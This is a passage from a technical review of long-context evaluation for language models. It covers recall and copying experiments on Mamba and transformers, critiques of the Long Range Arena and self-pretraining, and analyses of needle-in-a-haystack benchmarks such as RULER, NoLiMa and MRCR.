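Arora and colleagues tried only four learning rates for each design, which could miss the narrow range in which recurrent models succeed. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* reports more than 3,000 runs with more closely spaced learning rates. With a suitable rate, a two-layer Mamba solved the multi-query task at widths far below the sequence length. Hyena still trailed at small widths, so tuning doesn't explain all the differences between designs.

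The learning rate also affected how far models could extrapolate. Gu and Dao tried two rates on the induction task and reported the better one for each model. Mamba learned at both rates but extrapolated better at the higher one, where the transformers didn't learn at all.

Model shape can matter as much as size. Copying experiments in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* gave these results:

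| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

Someone who doubled Mamba's layers to match the transformer's parameter count would have concluded that Mamba can't copy. State size doesn't explain the difference between the 24-layer model, which failed, and the wide one. If each channel stores the same number of values, total state size is proportional to layers times width, so the 24-layer model's state is 45% larger and the counting bound allows it to store more.

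With a single layer, the usual ranking reverses. Mamba scored 99% on multi-query recall, while attention scored 2% regardless of its width. Adding a short convolution, which mixes each token with its neighbours, raised attention to 99%. Presumably the convolution links each token to the ones before it, as the first layer does in the two-layer copying construction. Comparisons of one-layer models are therefore weak evidence about real models, which have dozens of layers.

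### Where the pairs are

A high recall score can also depend on regularities in the test. In the standard multi-query task, all the pairs come at the start. You and colleagues trained a Mamba of 130 million parameters on this layout, on one with the pairs at the end, and on one with the pairs scattered, then tested each model on all three:

| Trained on | Tested: start | Tested: end | Tested: scattered |
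|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs at the start | 99.7% | 15.4% | 22.4% |
| Pairs at the end | 82.6% | 99.4% | 54.1% |
| Pairs scattered | 90.8% | 78.1% | 81.0% |

Queries have to come after the pairs they refer to, so moving the pairs later should, if anything, shorten the distance between them. The model in the top row had learned the positions where the pairs appeared in training. Pythia, the positive control, was also trained with the pairs at the start, but it still scored about 94% on both other layouts.

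Another of their tests shows the habit directly by putting the same key in each quarter of the input with a different value, so that any of the four values would be correct. A Mamba model trained with key-value pairs at the start mostly gave the value from the first quarter, and one trained with pairs at the end mostly gave the value from the last.

They also found that a model trained on one-token values scored 0% when values had two tokens. This result is less informative, since the model had never had to produce a second token. Training on two-token values gave almost perfect scores on both lengths.

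Quadrupling the state size raised the score in the top row's "end" test only from 15.4% to 35.9%. You et al. attribute the problem to Mamba's gates, which use the current token and a few before it to control what the state stores. They add a module that gives the gates information from much further back.

### Knowing what to keep

In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters the phone-book test with the name first, so the models needed to store only ten digits, about 33 bits. Accuracy still fell steadily as the phone book grew. But small Mamba models that Jelassi and colleagues trained specifically on a query-first lookup stayed perfectly accurate as strings grew, so the design can do this kind of task.

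Putting the word "target" before the correct entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books, while hardly changing the load or the distance. The word marked which entry to store as the model reached it, just as the special symbol in the induction task marked what Mamba had to store.

To check that the gates were responsible, Yarden and colleagues recorded the gate values on the ten digits in the run with the flag and copied them into the run without it. Accuracy rose nearly to the level with the flag, and copying in the other direction lowered it. Increasing the gate values on those digits by a constant factor made accuracy almost perfect, so the state could hold the number and the model could read it out. Without the flag, the digits' internal representation took nearly ten layers to show clearly that they belonged to the requested name, and the gates took several more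 to respond. By then, many of the layers that should have stored the number had already processed it.

### Recall and copying at 1,000 times the training length

Attention has its own difficulty with long inputs. Suppose the right token gets a score of 10 and all others get 0. Softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into weights, gives the right token 99.7% of the weight among 64 tokens but only 25% among 65,536. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, replaced softmax with a formula that sets low weights to exactly zero and adjusts its sharpness to the length of the input. They trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens and scored them by exact match on longer ones. These are the results for multi-query recall with keys and values of several tokens:

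| Length relative to training | 1× | 16× | 64× | 256× | 1,024× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 100% | 99.5% | 97.8% | 80.2% | 3.0% |
| Adaptive sparse attention | 100% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 95.3% |

Exact zeros alone weren't enough, since a version without the adjustment scored 66.8% at 256 times the training length, worse than softmax.

Softmax does surprisingly well here compared with Gu and Dao's transformers, which were close to chance at 16 times their training length on an apparently easier task. Half of the attention heads in Vasylenko and colleagues' models had no information about position, and the other half favoured recent tokens. Gu and Dao's transformers therefore probably did worse than Mamba largely because of how they encoded position.

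The advantage of sparse attention also depended on the task. At 64 times the training length, sparse attention copied 86.6% of strings exactly and softmax copied 85.5%, a negligible difference. If errors were independent, both models got around 99.99% of individual tokens right. Reversing strings was much harder: softmax accuracy fell to zero at twice the training length, while sparse attention still scored 56.7% at eight times the training length. No method could sort sequences at eight times the training length.

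Vasylenko and colleagues also trained 420-million-parameter models on 2,048-token inputs of ordinary text. On an easy needle test at 16,000 tokens, sparse attention scored 97.4% and softmax scored 0.8%. On a harder needle test, sparse attention dropped to 25.4% at 8,000 tokens, only four times the training length.

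## The Long Range Arena and models trained from scratch

Copying and recall tasks each test one narrow skill. *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) introduced a more varied suite of six classification tasks. Results on this suite provided much of the evidence that state-space models handle long-range dependencies better than transformers.

| Task | What the model must decide | Length | Chance | Transformer | S4 |
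|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | The result of nested operations on digits | 2,000 | 10% | 36.4% | 59.6% |
| Text | Whether a film review is positive | 4,000 | 50% | 64.3% | 86.8% |
| Retrieval | Whether one paper cites another | 2 × 4,000 | 50% | 57.5% | 90.9% |
| Image | Which of ten things a small photo shows | 1,024 | 10% | 42.4% | 88.7% |
| Pathfinder | Whether a dashed line joins two dots | 1,024 | 50% | 71.4% | 94.2% |
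| Path-X | The same, in a larger image | 16,384 | 50% | chance | 96.4% |

The models take text as input one byte at a time and images one pixel at a time, row by row. In the Retrieval task, they must reduce each of the two papers to a single vector before comparing them.

Tay and colleagues wanted tasks that were simple to set up, hard for current models, and small enough to run without industrial computing resources. They excluded pretraining because it takes so much computing, and because earlier papers had confused the benefits of a model's design with those of pretraining. Every model therefore started from random weights and learned only from the labels. They used the same settings for every model and warned that tuning might change the ranking.

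To show that the tasks were long-range, Tay and colleagues took their best transformer and measured the average distance between a token and the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention. This distance was high for every task. But a model that spreads its attention evenly over L tokens has an average distance of about L/3, so a transformer that had learned nothing about where to attend would also score high. Tay and colleagues acknowledged that a better model might need only shorter ranges.

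### The lead of the state-space models

None of the eleven models in the first comparison learned anything on Path-X. Mamba's predecessor S4 then solved it and averaged 86.1% over the six tasks, compared with 53.7% for the transformer, whose Path-X score was counted as 50%. *A Quantitative Review on Language Model Efficiency Research* (2023) drew the usual conclusion that state-space models and their relatives were significantly better at capturing long-range dependencies.

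S4 also starts training with an advantage over a transformer. Its output is a weighted sum of past inputs, and its initial matrices are chosen to make these weights decay slowly with distance, so even an untrained S4 has a smooth memory of past inputs. A transformer starts with nearly even attention and has to learn which positions to attend to.

### Pretraining on the task's own data

Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, added a stage before the usual training to separate the effect of a model's design from that of its initial weights. They hid part of each input (half of the pixels, 15% of the characters, or 10% of the ListOps symbols) and trained the model to fill it in. This stage, called self-pretraining, used only the task's own training set.

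| Model | Tasks | From scratch | After self-pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original size | All six | 53.7% | 81.3% |
| Larger transformer | All six | 74.3% | 86.2% |
| S4 | All six | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| S4 | PathX-256 | 67.8% | 87.1% |

S4's lead over the transformer shrank from 32 points to about half a point, but pretraining accounted for only part of this change. The larger transformer, which also encoded position by rotating its queries and keys, scored 21 points higher than the original even when trained from scratch.

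Longer training doesn't explain the gain from pretraining either. With 150 passes through the Image data in total, the larger transformer scored 75.0% when trained from scratch and 84.5% when the first 30 passes were spent on pretraining to fill in pixels. S4 scored 87.8% from scratch and 87.2% with pretraining.

PathX-256 is a version of Path-X with 65,536 pixels. S4 gained 19 points on it, although its architecture had not changed and so neither had the distance over which it could carry information. Transformers needed too much compute to run at that length, so S4 still had a practical advantage.

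A simpler recurrent model whose state-space parameters started at random scored 50.0% on Path-X when trained from scratch and 94.6% after self-pretraining. So the model could connect distant pixels, but training from random weights had not taught it to. A low score on the suite is therefore weaker evidence that a design cannot model long-range dependencies than that its starting assumptions suit the task poorly when it learns only from a limited set of labels.

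The fill-in stage can supply those assumptions instead. After it, S4's weights on past inputs differed considerably between tasks. On Text, they were more concentrated on nearby characters than the standard starting weights. On Path-X, they had peaks 128 steps apart, the width of the image, so the model had learned the layout of the rows. Amos and colleagues restated their case in a 2025 extended abstract, concluding that random starting weights greatly exaggerate the differences between architectures.

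### What self-pretraining teaches

Pretraining the original transformer to predict hidden digits raised its ListOps score from 36.4% to 59.8%. This gain is puzzling because the digits are random, so a model can rarely work out a hidden one. Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, looked for an explanation on all the tasks except Path-X, which required too much compute.

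In one experiment, transformers were trained from scratch with their attention weights frozen at random starting values. Compared with ordinary training, this made no difference on ListOps, Text and Retrieval, and it raised the Image score from 50.3% to 53.5%. Only the Pathfinder score fell, from 67.2% to chance. Ordinary training therefore gained little or nothing from adjusting attention on four of the five tasks, so the low scores on those tasks are weak evidence of how far attention can reach.

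In one-layer models, the benefit of self-pretraining came almost entirely from the weights that produce queries and keys. On the Image task, a model trained from scratch scored 48.6%. Copying only the query and key weights from a self-pretrained model raised this to 60.7%, while copying everything else gave 50.2%. The pretrained weights made each token attend mainly to its neighbours. This pattern remained when Coser and colleagues removed the input's content and left only the position signals.

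Self-pretraining therefore taught these small models to attend to nearby tokens, even though it improved their scores on a long-range benchmark. A built-in penalty on distant tokens also raised the from-scratch score on Image from 50.1% to 56.4%. On Pathfinder, the model with this penalty stayed at chance, whereas self-pretraining with ordinary position signals reached 85.1%.

Coser and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why labels alone can fail to teach this. Suppose a one-layer model averages its outputs over all L positions before classifying. If position i gives token j the weight a_ij, and X_j is that token's vector, the average is

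$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_i \sum_j a_{ij} X_j = \sum_j \left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_i a_{ij}\right) X_j$$

The classifier's input depends only on how much attention each token receives in total. If every position starts to attend slightly more to its neighbours, those totals can stay the same, so the labels provide no signal for or against the change. Training the model to fill in hidden tokens does provide a signal, because the loss compares the output at each position with the token that belongs there. The proof covers a simplified layer that starts with even attention, but not the original transformers, which classified from a special token instead of an average.

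The two papers disagree about what goes wrong without pretraining. Amos and colleagues found that most of their from-scratch models fitted the training data almost perfectly but did badly on new examples. Coser and colleagues found that self-pretraining also raised accuracy on the training data, which suggests that their from-scratch models had trouble learning the task itself. Each explanation could hold for different tasks and model sizes.

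### How much of the score is local

In *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) directly tested how much distant information the tasks require. They trained convolutional networks, in which each layer combines a position with a fixed number of neighbours on each side. As with sliding-window attention, each added layer extends the distance over which the network can combine information. The table compares their narrowest and widest networks with MEGA, the best model on the suite at the time, which mixes attention with a decaying average.

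| Task | Narrow reach, each side | Score | Wide reach, each side | Score | MEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 8 | 89.0% | 120 | 85.4% | 90.4% |
| Retrieval | 8 | 90.3% | 120 | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Image | 12 | 46.6% | 180 | 83.6% | 90.4% |
| ListOps | 12 | 45.2% | 180 | 52.7% | 63.1% |
| Pathfinder | 12 | 51.8% | 180 | 72.3% | 96.0% |

On the two text tasks, a network that could relate letters no more than eight places apart did almost as well as MEGA, and far better than the 2020 transformer. On Pathfinder, by contrast, the network scored near chance with a reach of up to 90 pixels, which is less than three rows of the image. At 180 pixels, it beat chance by only about half as much as MEGA did.

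These networks still used the whole input, because they averaged their outputs over all positions before classifying. A network could detect phrases such as "dull" or "loved it" anywhere in a review and in effect count them. Distant text could therefore affect the answer, but the network never had to relate passages that were far apart. This is a much weaker kind of long-range dependency than matching a tenant to a name 90 pages earlier.

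The text inputs are also long mainly because the suite encodes them as bytes, and four thousand bytes of English is only about 700 words. Tay and colleagues noted that models without pretraining score in the high 80s on the same reviews when they read words, but in the mid-60s when they read characters. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to be in learning to combine letters into words.

Xiong, Oğuz and colleagues (2022), in *Simple Local Attentions Remain Competitive for Long-Context Tasks*, called these inputs "artificially lengthened". They retuned eight efficient versions of attention on ListOps, Text and Retrieval. In the 2020 results, local attention was 12 points behind the best model on these three tasks. After retuning, each of the eight averaged between 59.3% and 61.7%, and sliding-window attention was 0.1 points behind the best, though it included one special token that could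 exchange information with every other token.

They then pretrained large versions of the same eight designs on long documents and found large differences between them. On TriviaQA, a test of questions about documents, the best local model scored 72.9 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer. Performer, which approximates full attention, scored 31.9 despite averaging 61.0% on the three tasks from the suite, so the suite would have been a poor guide to choosing between them.

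In *Viewing Transformers Through the Lens of Long Convolutions Layers*, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) improved transformers' scores on the suite by making attention smoother and more local, without adding trainable parameters. They treat smoothness and locality as general principles for long-range tasks. That may be partly right, because a model often has to recognise a word or an edge before it can relate it to something far away. But we would expect the same result if most of the tasks were local, and the convolution results make this the more likely explanation for the text tasks.

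### Rankings that depend on the choice of tasks

ListOps had a large effect on the first ranking, for a reason unrelated to distance. If the outermost operation is a maximum, the answer is usually 9, and if it is a minimum, the answer is usually 0. Miralles-González and colleagues calculated that always giving one of these answers scores about 17%, while choosing among 0, 4 and 9 according to the outermost operation scores about 36%. The models of 2020 scored either 16–18% or 34–37%. The 20-point gap may therefore reflect only whether a model had learned to use the first operator in the input.

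Averaging only the four tasks other than ListOps moves the Sparse Transformer from eighth place to first (by 0.02 points) and the ordinary transformer from second to fifth. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, several of whom had built the suite, argued more generally in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) that the choice of tasks alone can change which method appears best.

Even the best ListOps scores don't show that a model evaluates the whole expression. Miralles-González and colleagues examined a transformer that scored about 63% and found that it did no better than chance when the outermost operation was a sum modulo 10, which depends on every argument.

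Results on the Long Range Arena can differ sharply from results on other tests, as they do for Mamba. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) notes that the papers introducing Mamba and similar models report no scores on the suite. *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing* (Yu and Erichson, 2025) describes Mamba as performing poorly on it and concludes that the model struggles with long-range dependencies. Yet a small Mamba had perfect accuracy on the induction task across a million tokens.

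Yu and Erichson's explanation largely resolves the conflict. In Mamba, the content of each token determines what the state keeps. This suits language, where a few words carry most of the meaning, but there is little reason to keep pixels of one shade and discard those of another. Training was also unstable, and a single step could reduce an accurate model to chance accuracy. Yu and Erichson changed how Mamba's channels share weights and lowered the learning rate of its gates. The new version beat S4 on the suite and predicted text about as well as Mamba.

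### What the suite is still good for

The Long Range Arena's main strength is that it compares small models on the same data with little compute. S4 was much better than the transformers of 2020 at learning from a limited set of labels, which is a useful ability. Self-pretraining keeps the comparison fair in the sense Tay and colleagues intended, since no model sees outside data. However, it tripled the training time in the set-up of Coser and colleagues.

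Path-X is the task most likely to require distant information. The two dots can be far apart, and other dashed lines act as distractors, so counting local features shouldn't be enough. Even pixels that touch vertically are 128 places apart in the sequence. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can combine information across thousands of tokens. But neither Miralles-González and colleagues nor Coser and colleagues ran Path-X, so nobody in this debate has measured how well a local network performs on it.

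Researchers still use the suite as evidence of long-range ability. *WaveSSM* (Solozabal, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a test of how well models capture long-range dependencies, and introduces a state-space model in which each part of the state covers a limited stretch of the input. Versions of this model beat S4 on ListOps, Text, Retrieval and Image, the four tasks on which freezing a transformer's attention had not hurt performance. Three of the eight versions failed on Pathfinder, and all eight failed on Path-X.

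Solozabal and colleagues suggest that their model's strong locality may make it worse at modelling very long-range dependencies. Their main table compares it with the transformer scores from 2020, even though they cite Amos and colleagues. Self-pretraining their model on Path-X would be a good test of this explanation, because self-pretraining raised the simple recurrent model's accuracy on that task from chance to 94.6%.

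## Needle tests on pretrained language models

The Long Range Arena requires training a model from scratch for each test, which is impractical for a commercial language model. Evaluators usually give the finished model a needle test instead, hiding a fact (the needle) in filler text (the haystack).

### Kamradt's grid

Greg Kamradt published the best-known version, *Needle in a Haystack*, in 2023. The needle was a sentence recommending a sandwich in a San Francisco park, the haystack was a set of essays by Paul Graham, and the question was what to do in San Francisco. Kamradt varied the total length up to 128,000 tokens and the needle's depth from the start of the text to the end, then plotted the scores as a coloured grid. GPT-4 began to miss needles when the text was longer than about 73,000 tokens, mostly when they were in the first half.

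Depth is not the same as distance. With the question at the end,

$$\text{distance} \approx (1 - \text{depth}) \times \text{total length}$$

| Depth | 8,000 tokens in total | 16,000 tokens in total | 32,000 tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| 50% | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| 75% | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |

A distance of 8,000 appears three times here, in inputs of three different lengths. If the score falls along that diagonal, distance can't be the cause. A needle grid therefore contains more information than an ordinary distance sweep, but reporting only the average discards most of it.

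Models soon passed Kamradt's test because the needle is easy to find. It is out of place among essays on startups, it shares the words "San Francisco" with the question, and nothing else in the text could be the answer. A model with full attention can find it by matching words, much as the two-layer copying construction does.

Newer needle-test grids still separate some models. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) hid invented facts about fictional characters in Balzac's novels, so a model couldn't know the answers from training. When the facts were together in one paragraph and the input was as long as each model accepts, Gemini-2.5-flash answered 99% of the direct questions correctly at a million tokens, while Claude-4.5-haiku answered 68% at only 175,000. Results across lengths are harder to interpret because they made the shorter haystacks by summarising the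 novels, which changed the filler as well as the length.

Needle scores also depend on how readily a model answers. When Ebrahimzadeh and Salili told models to say so if the answer was not in the text, ChatGPT-5-mini's score at 272,000 tokens fell from 89% to 72%, although the text still contained the facts. Anthropic had found a larger effect in 2023. Claude 2.1's score on a needle test rose from 27% to 98% when its answer began with a phrase introducing the most relevant sentence, so the model was evidently already able to find the needle.

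### RULER, NoLiMa and MRCR

Later designs each remove one of the features that made the original test easy.

RULER, which Hsieh, Sun and colleagues released in 2024, has 13 tasks. Eight are needle tests, some with several needles or with many similar ones as distractors. In one tracing task, the model must follow a chain of variables that refer to one another. In two aggregation tasks, it must find the most common words in a long list, so no single passage contains the answer. The last two are questions about documents.

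RULER also popularised the idea of effective length, the longest input at which a model scores above a threshold. The threshold was 85.6%, the average that Llama-2-7B reached at 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 scored 96.6% at 4,000 tokens but fell below the threshold at 128,000, with 81.2%, so its effective length was 64,000 tokens, half its context window.

Effective length depends on the mix of tasks as well as the model. Suppose a model is perfect on the eight needle tasks and scores 60% on the other five. Its average is 84.6%, so it fails. If it scores 65% on those five, its average is 86.5% and it passes, although it gets over a third of the harder questions wrong.

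NoLiMa (2025), by Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, removes the words that the needle and the question share. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the needle says that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat Brandade. The model must know that Brandade contains fish. On NoLiMa, GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short inputs and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. The high score on short inputs shows that the extra reasoning step alone doesn't explain the lower score on long ones.

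Banerjee and colleagues also found that the wording of such questions does little to help a search find the needle. They used a standard embedding model to rank the lines of each haystack by similarity to the question. To be sure of including the needle, the search had to return about a fifth of the text (about 1,900 of 10,000 characters, or 202,000 of a million).

MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) comes from Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5. The haystack is a long conversation in which a user asks for many pieces of writing, and several of the requests are identical. At the end, the model must reproduce one of the pieces, such as the second poem about tapirs. The words "poem about tapirs" match all the tapir poems equally well, so the model also has to track their order.

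What a score means depends on the number of identical requests. In the version that OpenAI released in 2025, the score measures how similar the model's text is to the correct text. A model that finds both of two candidates and picks one at random averages at least 50%, since it is right half the time and may get partial credit for the rest. GPT-4.1 scored 57.2% with two candidates at 128,000 tokens and 46.3% at a million, so these scores don't show that it could tell the two apart.

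Picking at random from eight candidates gives 12.5% plus partial credit. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on this version at a million tokens and Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%. Opus 4.6 must usually have identified the right item, while Sonnet 4.5's score is close to the score from guessing.

### Length, interference and distractors

A longer haystack has more tokens, a greater average distance between the needle and the question, and usually more text that resembles the answer. Several experiments are designed to change only one of these.

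*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* found that padding the input with whitespace was enough to cause failures. Performance still fell as the input grew when the researchers placed the evidence immediately before the question, so the distance between the two wasn't the cause. It also fell when they masked the padding so that the model could attend only to the relevant tokens. Losses ranged from 13.9% to 85% across models and tasks. Having the model recite the evidence before solving the problem partly reduced the losses.

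*Unable to Forget* (2025) keeps the distance short and adds interference instead. The model reads a stream of updates to the same keys, such as one patient's successive blood pressure readings, and must report the latest value of each key. The correct values come just before the question, yet accuracy fell steadily towards zero as the number of overwritten values grew. More updates also make the input longer, but the wrong answers were typically earlier values of the same key, which points to interference. Telling the models to ignore the earlier values helped little.

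Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, varied the amount of misleading text while holding the total length fixed. Each input contained one passage with the answer to a question, and the rest was either a few simple sentences repeated over and over or "hard" distractors. These were Wikipedia passages on the same topic that didn't contain the answer. They placed the passages in random order and asked 200 questions in each condition. One of the smaller models scored as follows on questions that people had typed into a search engine:

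| Share of filler that is misleading | 4,000 tokens in total | 128,000 tokens in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0% | 87.0% |
| 3% | 89.0% | 78.0% |
| 10% | 89.5% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 82.5% | 62.0% |

Making the input 32 times longer lowered this model's score by only two points when the filler was harmless, but by about twenty when it was misleading. At 128,000 tokens, the first tenth of the distractors caused more than half of the total drop. The paper's title refers to this steep early drop.

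Gao and colleagues explain the shape of the curve with the softmax formula. If a share p of the filler is misleading, the attention weight on the right passage is roughly

$$\frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,a + p\,b}$$

where a is the total pull of the filler if all of it is harmless, and b the total pull if all of it is misleading. In the attention heads that retrieve information, they found that b was about 340 times a. When a is large, 10% misleading text should then cut the weight to about 3% of its original value. The model's accuracy fell much less than that, so the formula accounts for the shape of the curve better than for its size.

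Both a and b grow with the length of the input, so the formula depends on the amount of misleading text rather than its share. The paper's results fit this. A 128,000-token input with 3% misleading text contains about 4,000 misleading tokens, as many as a 4,000-token input made up entirely of misleading text. The scores at these two settings are 78.0% and 82.5%, a difference that is hard to tell from noise with 200 questions. On two other sets of single-step questions, the same comparison gives 90.5% against 90.0% and 86.0% against 89.0%. Most of the apparent effect of length in the bottom row of the table therefore seems to come from the number of distractors.

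Length had a larger effect on questions that require combining two facts. With harmless filler, the same model's score on these questions fell from 86.5% to 70.0%, which agrees with the finding that length hurts problem-solving even when the evidence is easy to find. But Qwen3-Next-80B, the largest model in the study, scored 88.5% on the two-fact questions at 4,000 tokens and 90.0% at 128,000.

Gao and colleagues also shortened the inputs by deleting filler, removing only misleading passages in one series and only random passages in the other. As the inputs shrank from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both series. The results diverged only at the end, when the first series had almost no misleading text left and the second had little else. A system that filters its search results may therefore gain little more from removing most of the misleading passages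 than from removing as many random ones.

### When the search itself is hard

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) uses a haystack in which nothing stands out. The model reads about 26,000 random eight-letter strings, 128,000 tokens in all, and must find the one place where five in a row are in alphabetical order. Hundreds of runs of four occur by chance, so the model has to check the order of neighbouring strings throughout the list.

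Claude Opus 4.6 found the sorted run of five strings in 97% of cases, but in only 23% when asked for the longest sorted run in the list without being told that it had five strings. Its score fell to 1% when eight decoys, each with a single pair out of order, were scattered through the list, but was 98% when the same kind of decoys were next to the target.

The total length was about the same in every condition, so something other than length caused these large differences. But placing the decoys beside the target does more than undo the scattering. Nine nearly sorted sequences in one place are conspicuous, which may help the model find the target. On word lists taken from real documents, clustered decoys raised Opus 4.6's score from 61% without decoys to 93%. Scattered decoys lowered its score on those lists only to 49%, and GPT-5.4's score stayed at 36%, so adding eight decoys evidently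 doesn't always cause the collapse to 1%.

Another experiment used shorter strings, which raised the number of strings from 26,000 to 60,000 without changing the token count. GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10%. Reporting only the token count would hide this difference.

Models failed this benchmark mainly because they reached their output limit, usually 16,000 tokens including reasoning. Some open models copied out large parts of the list while searching it. A low score may therefore mean that a model found a slow method and ran out of tokens before finishing, rather than that it lost information in a long input. Jain and Velingker found that raising the output limit improved GPT-5.4's scores, though its scores on the harder versions stayed below those on the basic one.

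### Finding the evidence and using it

A wrong answer on a needle test doesn't show whether the model failed to find the needle or failed to work out the answer from it. In *Beyond the Needle's Illusion*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose scoring the two steps separately. A system first names the documents that contain the evidence, then answers the question. Their 483 questions come with documents that nearly fit, such as one about the right company but the wrong year.

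The published results only partly provide this separation, because they give document scores for search systems and answer scores for language models. As the collection grew from 64,000 to 326 million tokens, the share of multi-document questions for which the best search system found every required document fell from 80% to 30%. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, which read the whole collection, scored 3.55 out of 5 for its answers at 64,000 tokens and 3.28 at a million. Lin and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is telling similar documents apart, not length itself. That may be right, but the larger collections also contained more competing documents, so these results can't distinguish the two effects.

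Banerjee and colleagues scored both parts for language models by numbering the lines of the haystack and asking each model to cite the lines that support the answer. In one condition, they added a second needle stating the background fact that the question relies on. Gemini-3-Flash cited each needle more than 99% of the time. Sonnet-4.5 cited the needle about the character in 64.6% of cases and the one with the background fact in 21.4%.

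A model that doesn't cite the second needle may still have read it, so the missing citation is weak evidence that the model overlooked it. A model that already knows Brandade contains fish doesn't need that needle to answer. One condition tested this by replacing the second needle with one that contradicted common knowledge, so the right answer depended on the text. GLM-5.2's accuracy fell only from 79% to 72%, which suggests that it usually used what it had read. The Sonnet models and GPT-4o did much worse in this condition, especially when they had to both answer correctly and cite the right lines.

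Asking for line numbers also raised the accuracy of the Sonnet and Gemini models' answers by 9 to 19 points on haystacks of 300,000 to 900,000 characters. Having a model recite its evidence first has a similar benefit. Two needle scores are therefore comparable only if the models had to answer in the same format.

### What a copying head does to the score

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, report perhaps the largest improvement on a needle test from a small change to a model. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on texts of 4,096 tokens, with and without an extra output component that copies from the input. The component raised the needle score from 14.3% to 99.4% in a model whose layers use a sliding window of 256 tokens, and from 49.7% to 54.8% in a model with full attention.

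An ordinary language model computes the probability of each possible next token with a final layer called the head. The copying head adds a second set of probabilities. It weights all earlier positions with queries and keys, as attention does, and gives each token the total weight of the places where it occurs. The model then mixes the two:

$$p(\text{token}) = (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{ordinary}}(\text{token}) + \lambda\, p_{\text{copy}}(\text{token})$$

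The model learns to set λ, the weight on the copying head, at each step. If λ is 0.9 and the right token gets a probability of 0.98 from the copying head and 0.01 from the ordinary head, its combined probability is 0.883. The copying head is not limited to the window, so it gives the windowed model a direct connection to every earlier token.

The needle was a seven-digit number, and the haystack consisted of 15 neutral sentences repeated until they filled the input. The grid had eight depths and seven lengths, from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The averages are easier to understand length by length:

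| Total length | Window | Window with copying | Full attention | Full attention with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| 2,000 and 4,000 | 12.5% | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| 8,000 | 12.5% | near 100% | 48% | 84% |
| 16,000 to 64,000 | 12.5% | near 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 14.3% | 99.4% | 49.7% | 54.8% |

The ordinary windowed model found the needle only when it was within the last 256 tokens. The needle was inside that window at the greatest depth for all seven lengths, and at the next depth only for 1,000-token inputs, where it was about 143 tokens from the end. These are 8 of the 56 grid cells, so the 14.3% measures the share of cells that put the needle inside the window.

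The full-attention average also depends largely on which lengths the grid includes. This model is almost perfect up to the length it was trained on, gets about half right at twice that length, and finds nothing at longer lengths. If the grid had stopped at 4,000 tokens, the model would have scored nearly 100%, and the copying head would have appeared to add nothing. Both full-attention models would have scored zero on a grid that started at 16,000.

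The same copying head worked at 64,000 tokens in one model and failed at 16,000 in the other. A likely reason is that the windowed layers never compare tokens more than 255 positions apart, so a longer input doesn't expose them to unfamiliar distances. They keep supplying the copying head with usable queries and keys, while the full-attention layers break down and stop doing so. The 99.4% score is therefore good evidence that this model can look up one item at 16 times its training length, but weak evidence about load or distractors, because the number to be retrieved contains only about 23 bits and nothing else in the haystack resembles it.

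Scores on broader tests rose much less:

| Test | Window | Window with copying | Full attention | Full attention with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle grid | 14.3 | 99.4 | 49.7 | 54.8 |
| RULER, 4,000 to 16,000 tokens | 7.9 | 29.2 | 33.6 | 39.6 |
| BABILong, up to 16,000 tokens | 13.8 | 16.1 | 26.4 | 32.0 |
| LongBench, 16,000 tokens | 7.4 | 13.4 | 10.4 | 12.2 |

The windowed model with copying scores twice as high as the ordinary full-attention model on the needle grid, but lower on RULER and on BABILong, a test of simple reasoning. It scores higher on LongBench, a collection of document and code tasks, where its largest gain by far is on a classification task whose labels it could copy from examples in the prompt.

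At 4,000 tokens, the copying head's effect varied widely across RULER tasks. On the simplest needle task, it raised the windowed model's score from 8% to 100%. When the needle was a random 32-character identifier, the score rose only from 3% to 36%, compared with 68% for ordinary full attention. The distances are similar in both tasks, so the greater load probably explains the smaller gain. When the haystack consisted entirely of other needles, the score stayed at 3%, and on the tracing task it fell from 0.4% to zero.

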